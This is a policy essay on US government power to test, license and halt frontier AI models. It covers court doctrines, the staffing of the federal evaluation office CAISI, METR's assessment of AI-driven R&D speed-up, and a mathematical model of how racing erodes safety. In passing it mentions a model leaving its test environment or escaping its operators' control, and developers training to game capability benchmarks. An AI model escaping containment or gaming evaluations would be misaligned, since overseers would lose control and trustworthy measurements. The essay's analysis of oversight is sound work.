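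Export controls rest on a different statute, but the same reasoning could apply to them. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) applies a test from Gorsuch's opinion, which is whether the president would have any constitutional power over the subject without the statute. For tariffs, the answer was no. Del Terzo thinks it is also no for sales of civilian technology abroad, but less clear for military technology, because the president commands the armed forces. Frontier models are hard to classify as civilian or military because the same model can summarize a contract and attack a computer network.

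The government's best answer is that the Export Control Reform Act is more specific than IEEPA. Congress passed it in 2018 to replace export controls that had relied on emergency declarations for 17 years. That makes the chip controls fairly secure, but it gives less support to the June order against Anthropic, which covered almost every foreign use of a chatbot.

Elena Chachko proposes another approach in Notice & Comment's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*. Judges would presume that a president cannot use a broad emergency law to get around a specific statute that normally covers the same subject. Courts have not formally adopted this rule, though Chachko finds that several recent decisions fit it. Under this approach, a president who wanted to restrict exports of a model would generally have to use the export statute and follow its procedures. No specific statute governs releases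 within the United States, so the approach would leave more room for emergency action there than the major questions doctrine does, though IEEPA would still require a foreign element.

### Who decides what a statute means?

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, even when the judges preferred a different one. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if it is well reasoned and consistent over time.

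Under *Chevron*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have defended treating chatbot use as an export by arguing that this was a permissible reading of the statute. Now it would have to persuade a judge that this was the best reading, and its earlier opinions on cloud software would count against it.

However, *Loper Bright* interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted export controls from most of that Act, so a company may have trouble getting a judge to hear its case. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) described a constitutional claim as about the only way an exporter could get into court. A company could also argue that officials had plainly gone beyond their statute, but judges rarely accept that argument.

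*Loper Bright* also leaves agencies any discretion that Congress has clearly given them. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), for example, lets the president decide what information is needed. A judge would check that a demand for safety tests stayed within the DPA's purposes, but should not second-guess how useful each test was.

### How much power can Congress hand over?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, which it cannot delegate. But Congress can leave the details to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy to follow and limits on the agency's authority. This rule is easy to satisfy. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for breaking it only twice, both in 1935, according to a *Harvard Law Review* note on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

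In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which telephone companies pay into a fund for poor and rural customers. Congress set no maximum payment, but it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount and described the services the fund should support. Six justices found this enough guidance. The Court would probably also uphold an AI law that required a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

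The limits on giving power to private bodies matter more for the AI bills, because the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private verifiers. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a law under which private parties only made recommendations. The telephone fund passed this test because a private company prepares the figures but the FCC makes the final decision.

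A law could safely let a verifier examine a model and recommend that the Commerce Department block it. The law would face greater legal risk if it made the verifier's refusal final, or if it let the largest developers write binding standards for their smaller competitors.

### Are weights and answers speech?

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the rules worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme" and violated the First Amendment. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the judges held that source code can be speech but stressed that not all software is.

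The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and the judges sent the case back to the trial court in 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Other courts still found the ruling persuasive. An article in the legal publication Lawfare cites *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it. The judges saw the order as aimed at what the program did, not at the ideas in it.

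Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's code, because people can't read them as programmers read source code. Another Lawfare article makes the best argument for protecting them, which is that a language model is a model of human expression and should therefore count as speech itself. Even so, the article accepts that the government can regulate AI. Judges could follow *Corley* and give weights some protection while allowing rules aimed at abilities such as hacking. A ban on publishing weights would be the hardest to defend, because it looks most like the rule Bernstein challenged.

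A model's answers have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection, since people read them to learn things, but the question is still open. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes an early ruling in which a judge doubted that "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. The paper's position is persuasive for ordinary answers, because readers have their own right to receive information, whoever or whatever wrote it.

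The government can restrict even protected speech if it has a strong enough reason and a narrow enough rule. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups. An order to block detailed instructions for making a virus could survive on similar grounds. Closing a whole chatbot to stop those answers would be much harder to justify if the developer could reliably filter them out.

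### Can the government demand safety reports?

The First Amendment also limits laws that make people speak. Judges usually apply their strictest test to a law that requires someone to say something specific. They are more lenient when a law requires a business to give customers plain facts about its product, such as the ingredients in food.

California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. But he reviewed it more closely than courts usually review disclosure rules, and he said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end, Lawfare reported.

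A federal reporting law would be safer in court if it required companies to report facts that officials can check, such as "Our model left its test environment on July 9," rather than opinions on disputed subjects, such as "We think this model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe." In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, partly because it required them to take positions on controversial topics. A requirement to report only to the government should also be easier to defend than a requirement to publish, though the public would learn less.

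### Trade secrets and the right to a hearing

Test results and training methods can be trade secrets, which the law treats as property. A federal employee who discloses one without legal authority commits a crime. The leading constitutional case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about safety data that pesticide makers had to submit before selling their products. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data after promising to keep it secret, but owed nothing for data that a company had submitted knowing the government could disclose it.

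An AI law could therefore specify from the start which results officials will publish. Developers' one good reply would be to cite a 2015 case in which the Court refused to apply the pesticide ruling to raisin growers, because raisins are not dangerous and selling them is not a special favor from the government. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is more like a pesticide than like raisins.

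The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally requires officials to give a company notice and a chance to respond before they take away its property. They can act first in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's inspectors destroy rotting food without a prior hearing, as long as the owner could sue afterwards.

National security does not cancel this right. In 2012, President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that Ralls should have been able to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. More recently, the Supreme Court required the government to give notice and a chance to be heard to people it wanted to deport under a wartime law of 1798, as Notice & Comment recounts. Anthropic could have made a similar claim about the June export letter, which gave no specific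 details of the danger. An urgent threat might have excused the lack of a warning, but not a later refusal to share unclassified evidence.

A developer has more protection for a model already on sale than for one still waiting for a licence. If a law says that officials "may" approve a model, the developer has little it can claim as property. If the law says they "shall" approve any model that meets written criteria, a developer whose model meets them can demand a fair procedure.

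### One rule on two foundations

Suppose that in 2027 the Commerce Department bans the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until officials approve it. The department could base the rule on the DPA, or on a new act of Congress that expressly creates the approval system.

| Legal test | Rule based on the DPA | Rule based on a new act |
|---|---|---|
| Clear permission | Fails: the DPA does not mention approving products for sale | Passes |
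| Best reading of the statute | Probably fails: section 705 covers information | Passes if the rule stays within the act |
| Limits on delegation | Probably never reached | Passes if the act gives officials a standard to apply |
| Free speech | Serious risk | Serious risk, but Congress can reduce it |
| Trade secrets | The DPA's confidentiality rule helps | Depends on what the act promises |
| Notice and hearing | The department would have to invent a procedure | Congress can write one |

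The DPA version would almost certainly lose. LawAI, as well as Ball and Frazier, reached similar conclusions about compulsory licensing and review under existing law. The vote could be more lopsided than the 6–3 tariff ruling. Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented in that case, but all three had voted against EPA in 2022, and Kavanaugh's argument about foreign affairs would do little to support a rule covering sales to Americans.

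A new act would settle the question of permission, but developers could still call the system censorship before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court required a short deadline, a quick ruling by a judge, and proof from the censor that the First Amendment did not protect the film. Congress could include similar protections in an AI act, such as a 30-day limit on reviews, after which the department would have to ask a court for more time. Congress could also limit the criteria to what a model can do, so that officials could not reject a model for the political content of its output.

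TikTok's history suggests that a careful statute can survive in court where an emergency order failed. Del Terzo notes that after judges blocked the 2020 IEEPA restrictions, Congress passed a targeted law in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld. But that law addressed a foreign adversary's control of an app, and a licensing rule for every American frontier developer would be broader. A court would therefore probably demand good evidence that testing reduces a serious danger and that milder rules would not be enough. A well-drafted licensing act would probably survive for hosted models, but the outcome for open weights is harder to predict.

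### Do the courts encourage private pressure?

Some evidence suggests that these doctrines encourage officials to make private requests rather than publish rules. A compulsory approval rule would probably fail without a new statute, but officials can make requests without one. Partly for that reason, Ball and Frazier recommended voluntary testing. They thought developers would agree to it to avoid blame for a cyberattack and to keep compulsory rules "off the table".

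A company also has trouble suing over a government request, because courts usually review only final decisions with legal consequences. The White House said OpenAI needed no permission to release GPT-5.6. Outsiders have even more trouble, because they may lack standing, meaning enough of a personal stake to sue. In Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a commentary on the June shutdown, Dean Ball asks who besides the AI companies would have standing.

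Developers also have a financial incentive to cooperate. Importers who paid the unlawful tariffs can seek refunds, which the customs agency estimated at roughly $166 billion. A developer that delays a launch has paid the government nothing that could be refunded, so it probably won't recover its lost sales even if it wins in court. A lawsuit would probably also have taken longer than OpenAI's restricted launch did.

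Other evidence suggests that the courts are not the main cause. Under Biden, BIS proposed its formal reporting rule in September 2024, less than three months after *Loper Bright*. Trump then ended the reporting duty, though no court had ordered him to. His administration generally discourages new rules, so it might have preferred informal requests even if judges still deferred to agencies.

Judges have little power over export controls, so if fear of lawsuits explained the secrecy, officials should have been most willing to publish rules in this area. They used a private letter against Anthropic in June, but published the November rule on remote access to chips. Court review was equally weak in both cases, so something else must explain the difference, such as the urgency officials felt in June.

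Companies also do not always give in. Anthropic filed two lawsuits within a week of the Pentagon's formal supply chain designation, and xAI sued California. No one seems to have systematically counted how often companies resist private requests, and the known cases are a poor sample because requests that companies quietly accept may never become public.

The courts can also act against informal threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent lists of "objectionable" books to booksellers' suppliers and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but the suppliers stopped selling the ones it listed. The Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce a company in order to suppress speech. A developer could use these cases if it could show that releasing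 a model was speech and that officials had threatened it. Kessler's July warning to uncooperative developers would help the developer's case, though it was not a threat over a particular model.

The limits on old statutes explain why the administration's testing framework is voluntary, but they are a poor explanation for its secrecy, because publishing a truly voluntary framework carries little legal risk. The risk would rise if officials treated the framework as compulsory in practice, since a developer could then cite the published text to argue that officials had made a binding rule without authority from Congress.

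## Does the government have the staff and the knowledge to use its tools?

CAISI, the federal office that assesses frontier models, had roughly 30 staff in July 2026. By Rasser's count, it had received about $30 million since 2024 and completed more than 40 evaluations, a respectable output for an office of that size. By November, the Commerce Department had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

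The US center for AI safety has a regular budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the figure for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million because it counts a loan from a federal technology fund.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
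| CAISI | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | About 30 | Tests frontier models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80 million | More than 100 technical staff | Tests frontier models |
| BIS | About $235 million in fiscal 2026 | Several hundred | Runs all export controls, including those on chips and models |
| Aviation safety office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | About $1.7 billion in 2024 | More than 7,000 | Certifies aircraft, airlines, pilots and mechanics |

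The FAA comparison exaggerates the shortage, since that agency oversees thousands of companies and there are only about five American frontier labs. The British comparison is fairer, because CAISI and the British institute do much the same job. IFP calculates that CAISI would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does.

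BIS does not appear to report its AI spending separately. Its staff also handle everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, and the November 2026 rule on remote access now requires licences for advanced chips going to four countries in that region.

### Three directors and no published results

CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. That month, Axios reported that newer employees across its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), expected to be fired. In April 2026 the department hired a new director and dismissed that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run CAISI as well.

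The agencies around it have shrunk too. NIST has lost more than 700 positions since the start of 2025, according to CyberScoop (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three bodies that run testing under the June order, shrank by nearly 1,000 staff between January 2025 and the spring of 2026. The administration then proposed cutting the agency's budget by $707 million, MeriTalk reported.

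CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered the office to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). By November the office had stopped, so outsiders can't see how recent models did on its tests. It still publishes testing methods, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

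Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others expect closer ties to bring CAISI more money and attention. No one has shown that a finding was altered, but it would be hard for outsiders to tell as long as the results are unpublished.

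### What an agency must be able to do before it halts a model

An agency that wants to block a model on good grounds needs four abilities, and CAISI has them to very different degrees.

1. It must see the model before release. CAISI can do this only with the developer's consent, which five companies have given in testing agreements. Meta is not on Rasser's list of them.
2. It must run its own tests. CAISI can do this for hacking, biology and chemistry. According to NIST (2026), developers waive their terms of service so that its testers can try to break a model's safeguards, and it leads a task force through which the NSA, the Energy Department and others lend their expertise.
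3. It must judge the developer's own evidence, such as internal test results and explanations of why a risk is low. CAISI has little visible record of doing this, and the best public examples come from a nonprofit.
4. It must check afterwards that the developer obeyed. CAISI has no right to enter a developer's offices or read its logs.

The fourth can be easy or hard, depending on what officials want to stop. If they order a hosted model off the market, the developer disables it, and anyone can confirm that by trying to log in. If they order a company to stop using a model internally, they could confirm that it had stopped only by checking the company's records. To stop a training run, they would have to know which data centers hold enough chips, then send in inspectors or install monitoring equipment.

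*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the steps a halt might need by how ready the technology is. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors such a halt. They found no technological hurdle to government evaluations, mandatory reporting, tracking of chip shipments or inspections of data centers. Defining dangerous levels of capability and protecting model weights from theft would take significant work. Chips that verify their own location or enforce limits on their use had no working prototypes, although Nvidia's tracking software suggests that location checks have since advanced.

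If those grades are right, a halt inside the United States depends more on legal access and trained people than on new inventions, except in the case of weights that have already leaked.

### How far officials depend on companies for facts

Ball and Frazier point out that developers often know what a model can do weeks or months before the people who have to defend against its misuse. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects the country's critical infrastructure, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

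METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of how much an outsider can learn about an AI company, and how much of that reaches the public. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Over eleven weeks, its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

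METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. One of their main measurements, an index of benchmark scores, rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When they included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, and they were not certain why.

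Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's staff had seen that evidence and could still publish their main conclusions and say that the company had made redactions, but readers did not get most of the reasons for those conclusions. The conclusions can support very different levels of alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets them as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, and nobody without the redacted material can properly check that interpretation.

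Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason to keep research methods out of a public document, and safety advocates who want AI to slow down should probably welcome it. But it doesn't justify withholding those methods from government evaluators who are bound to secrecy.

An earlier document shows what the public version of a report can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was defensible, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but an official deciding whether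 a threshold of two had been crossed would have wanted the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Judging this kind of evidence takes skill as well as access. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

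Studying a developer also takes time. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. If CAISI did the same at five developers every quarter, it would need ten or eleven people working on this full-time, more than a third of its staff.

### Eighteen months is five doublings

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 20, 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

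Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passes. The horizon would therefore have doubled five times by then, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work.

This doesn't mean models would be 32 times as intelligent or dangerous. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that researchers can check, so the figure is weak evidence of how well models can do other things, such as persuade people or run a laboratory. A model that succeeds only half the time is also too unreliable for many jobs.

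The forecast is sensitive to the doubling time, which was about seven months from 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, the horizon would grow only sixfold in 18 months. The measurements are uncertain too. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein called an earlier set "extremely noisy" because the newest model had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most, and that developers deliberately train for those kinds of tasks. METR has since added harder tasks, which partly addresses the shortage of tasks but not the objection about training.

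Even the slower pace is a problem for a law that specifies a particular test. The problem is smaller if the law lets an agency revise its tests and the agency has the staff to do it. But evaluators cannot learn how long a five-month task takes a skilled person until someone has spent five months on it, and by then the horizon would have doubled again.

Federal budgeting is at least as slow as legislation. The administration prepared its fiscal 2027 request of $27 million for CAISI before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed the figure as $28 million. Congress still had not passed the budget in early December, and under a stopgap law agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate. By then, planning had turned to fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

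### Paying for people who can do the work

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the administration's own AI plan assigns to it. Representative Jay Obernolte says it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has told Obernolte that the office "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). Because more funding has this support and even the highest figure is less than the price of two fighter jets, the shortage looks more like neglect than deliberate restraint.

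Higher pay alone won't fill the posts. In its budget request, NIST planned to hire 34 people, including two specialists in offensive hacking, and to pay most of its scientists $143,913 or $169,279. Frontier developers pay several times that. IFP assumes $195,200 for a typical technical employee and wants special authority to pay senior researchers more. These raises would narrow the gap but not close it, so the office also has to offer things a company can't, such as access to classified information. Letting staff publish would help too.

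Borrowing experts is quicker. Rasser suggests borrowing them from the NSA and the national laboratories, which avoids the conflict of interest in borrowing them from AI companies. IFP considers temporary assignments a stopgap that could not sustain even the smaller version of the office.

Approved private evaluators could add skills the government lacks, and METR's work shows how good such evaluators can be. That work also shows that Congress would need to require that evaluators be allowed to send CAISI the complete report, though developers could still redact the public version.

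Graded remedies need the most staff. Officials who order a shutdown only have to confirm that the model is off. If they order a patch, someone has to attack the patched model and decide whether the patch holds, and if they restrict access, someone has to review the logs. A short-staffed government is therefore likely to fall back on its bluntest tools. Rasser's 72-hour emergency review depends on the same investment, because reviewers could only check a claim that quickly if they had tested the model before its release.

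### Who would the regulator serve?

A larger agency can still rely on the companies it oversees. The FAA had thousands of safety staff, but it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. It also depended on Boeing to explain how powerful a piece of the plane's flight control software had become, and Boeing did not fully do so. Two 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

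CAISI is close to the industry. When the administration reformed it in 2025, NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The SI Force may go further and let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, because one company's private warning to a cabinet secretary took a rival's product off the market. He argues that a statutory agency would carry strictly less of this risk. That claim goes too far, because companies would have more to gain from capturing a permanent agency with power to block models than from capturing an informal process, and a captured agency could give bad decisions the force of law. Still, he proposes sensible safeguards, including fixed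 and staggered terms for leaders, a waiting period before officials can take industry jobs, and regular review by Congress's auditors.

Putting CAISI into law also has support on the right. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, recommends in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Congress protect CAISI from political turnover. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* predicts that stability would also attract talent. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

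The proposals conflict over who should pay. Rasser wants Congress to fund the agency so that it never depends on industry fees. IFP supports the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation that lets companies and philanthropies support NIST's work, including CAISI's. The foundation might raise money sooner than Congress provides it, but some could come from developers whose models CAISI tests. Congress could let the foundation accept money from everyone except those developers.

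Another of Rasser's safeguards, unclassified written findings, needs no new law. CAISI was publishing such findings until this year.

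## Does describing AI as a race with China change which tools are used?

Staff, money and legal authority limit what federal officials can do about frontier AI. Their policy preferences also depend partly on whether they see AI development as a race between countries that one side will win. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Senator Ted Cruz drew a common conclusion that year when he said the way to beat China was to innovate, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

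### The argument for putting rules off

The most persuasive version of the race argument is about safety as well as power. Whoever first builds very powerful AI may gain a military and economic advantage that nobody can overcome, and could then decide how everyone else uses the technology. If American developers spend months on tests that Chinese developers skip, China might get there first with a less careful system controlled by an authoritarian government, and American safety rules would have made the world less safe. On this view, the United States should win first and then write the rules from a position of strength. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument to Congress in 2023, warning that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values.

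Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, breaks this reasoning into premises about how much rules slow developers, how long a lead lasts and whether being first makes a country safer. The full argument also assumes that China is racing and that the rules can wait:

1. China is running the same race and would not slow down if the United States did.
2. Safety rules slow American developers enough to matter.
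3. A lead lasts long enough to be worth having.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse for safety than a less careful American one.
5. The United States can add the rules later.

There is little direct evidence on how much safety rules slow AI developers. Abiri draws on research into environmental regulation, which mostly found small effects on competitiveness. But power plants are a loose comparison for AI, whose products are out of date within months.

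The race with China is a weak argument against testing and reporting rules, but a serious one against limits on research computing or capability growth that bind only American companies. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and a new law adds a 30-day review. The January 1 model comes out on January 31, and the July 1 model on July 31. If the engineers keep training the next model during each review, the developer loses 30 days once, not 30 days per model. Foreign rivals also have to wait 30 days longer before they can distill each model. Under a limit on research computing or capability growth, as in the draft SAFE AI Act, the lost time would add up because each new model would build on a weaker one.

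Abiri has better evidence that leads are short. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell during 2024 from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, though this exaggerates the change because a gap has to shrink when both sides approach a perfect score. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing power at the time and nearly 12 times its private AI investment. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still put China roughly six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

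Supporters of the race argument reasonably reply that a short lead could grow if AI systems start doing most AI research, because the developer that was six months ahead would then also be improving faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before gives this some support. But faster progress leaves less time to notice that a model is dangerous, so it makes both the lead and the rules more valuable.

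Whether a Chinese lead would be worse depends on which danger is being considered. Someone who fears that a government will use AI for surveillance or conquest has strong reasons to prefer an American lead. The case is much weaker for accidents, because a model that escapes its operators' control could do the same harm whichever country built it.

China also regulates AI more than people who make the race argument usually acknowledge. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that it adopted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. By the end of 2025, companies had filed more than 700 models. No US federal law requires a comparable assessment or filing.

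These rules were not designed mainly to prevent catastrophes, however. They require services to follow "core socialist values", and they cover only products for the public, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally without breaking them. In 2023, Beijing also dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, apparently to help its industry. The rules disprove the claim that China leaves AI unregulated, but they provide little evidence of how well its developers contain their most capable models.

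The last premise is hard to apply in practice because there is no agreed definition of winning. For some Biden administration officials, it meant achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, defined it as a world that runs on American technology. That contest could last for decades, and companies could argue in any year that it was too early for rules. Amodei has stopped waiting, and in June 2026 he endorsed mandatory testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models.

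### Is China in the same race?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Americans have misread China's aims. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and other users to adopt AI, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require.

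*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" and says the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

Chinese leaders clearly want to compete in AI, but the record contains no sign that Beijing is rushing toward AGI regardless of the consequences. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in AI's core technologies, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip suggests it is not in such a rush. China's internal debates are hard to see from outside, so a word missing from a published plan is weak evidence about secret programs.

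A country can wrongly assume that its rival is racing or that its rival has stopped. The United States began building the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would get one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere close, but the American project continued. In 1960 many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful. However, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, when the United States had already given up its own.

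### How a race can cause an accident

If both countries are racing, that may be a reason for rules rather than against them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of the danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model describes them with four quantities:

- **Capability** (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
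- **Safety** (*s*) is how careful a team chooses to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity** (*e*) is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams is *n*.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

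Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and enmity are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01. A win is worth 0.8 points more to it than a loss, so its expected payoff would rise by 0.008. But it already has a 50% chance of winning, and in that case it would face 0.01 more risk, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The cut is therefore worthwhile, and the other team has the same incentive.

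The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another cut are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is 50%, although both teams would be better off if they had stayed at 0.8. In general, the teams settle at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at 1 if *µ*/(*en*) is greater than 1. If enmity is 0.5, they settle at complete safety and the risk is zero.

The teams' knowledge matters too. These are the chances of disaster for two teams when *µ* is 1:

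| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners on safety.

The model can also be used to test the claim that a rule binding only American developers would backfire. Suppose a law holds one team to a safety level of 0.9, enmity is 1 and neither team knows anyone's capability. The rival does best by dropping to a safety level of about 0.75, because below that the added risk of disaster outweighs the gain in speed. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 20%. The regulated team wins less often, about 36% of the time instead of 50%, but in this case the rule still helps it, because its chance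 of winning without a disaster rises from 25% to about 33%.

The outcome changes if both teams know that the regulated team is slightly ahead, say by 0.3. Without the law, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.3 and win, with a 70% chance of disaster. With the law, the rival can win by choosing a level just below 0.6. The risk falls to about 40%, but the leader is certain to lose. A government that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster would reject the law. Supporters of the race argument have this situation in mind, and they are right that it can happen. A rule that held both teams to 0.9 would let the leader win with a risk of no more than 10%, which is the argument for an agreement.

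These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumptions that there is one winner, that precautions always cause delay and that only the winner can cause a disaster. If *µ* is 2 instead of 1, the risk in the first example disappears. Real developers also release a series of models and can learn from small accidents. The model is most useful for showing what makes racing dangerous, and China is only part of that. Five teams with enmity of just 0.5 face a 60% chance of disaster when they know nobody's capability, so competition among American companies could be dangerous even if China dropped out.

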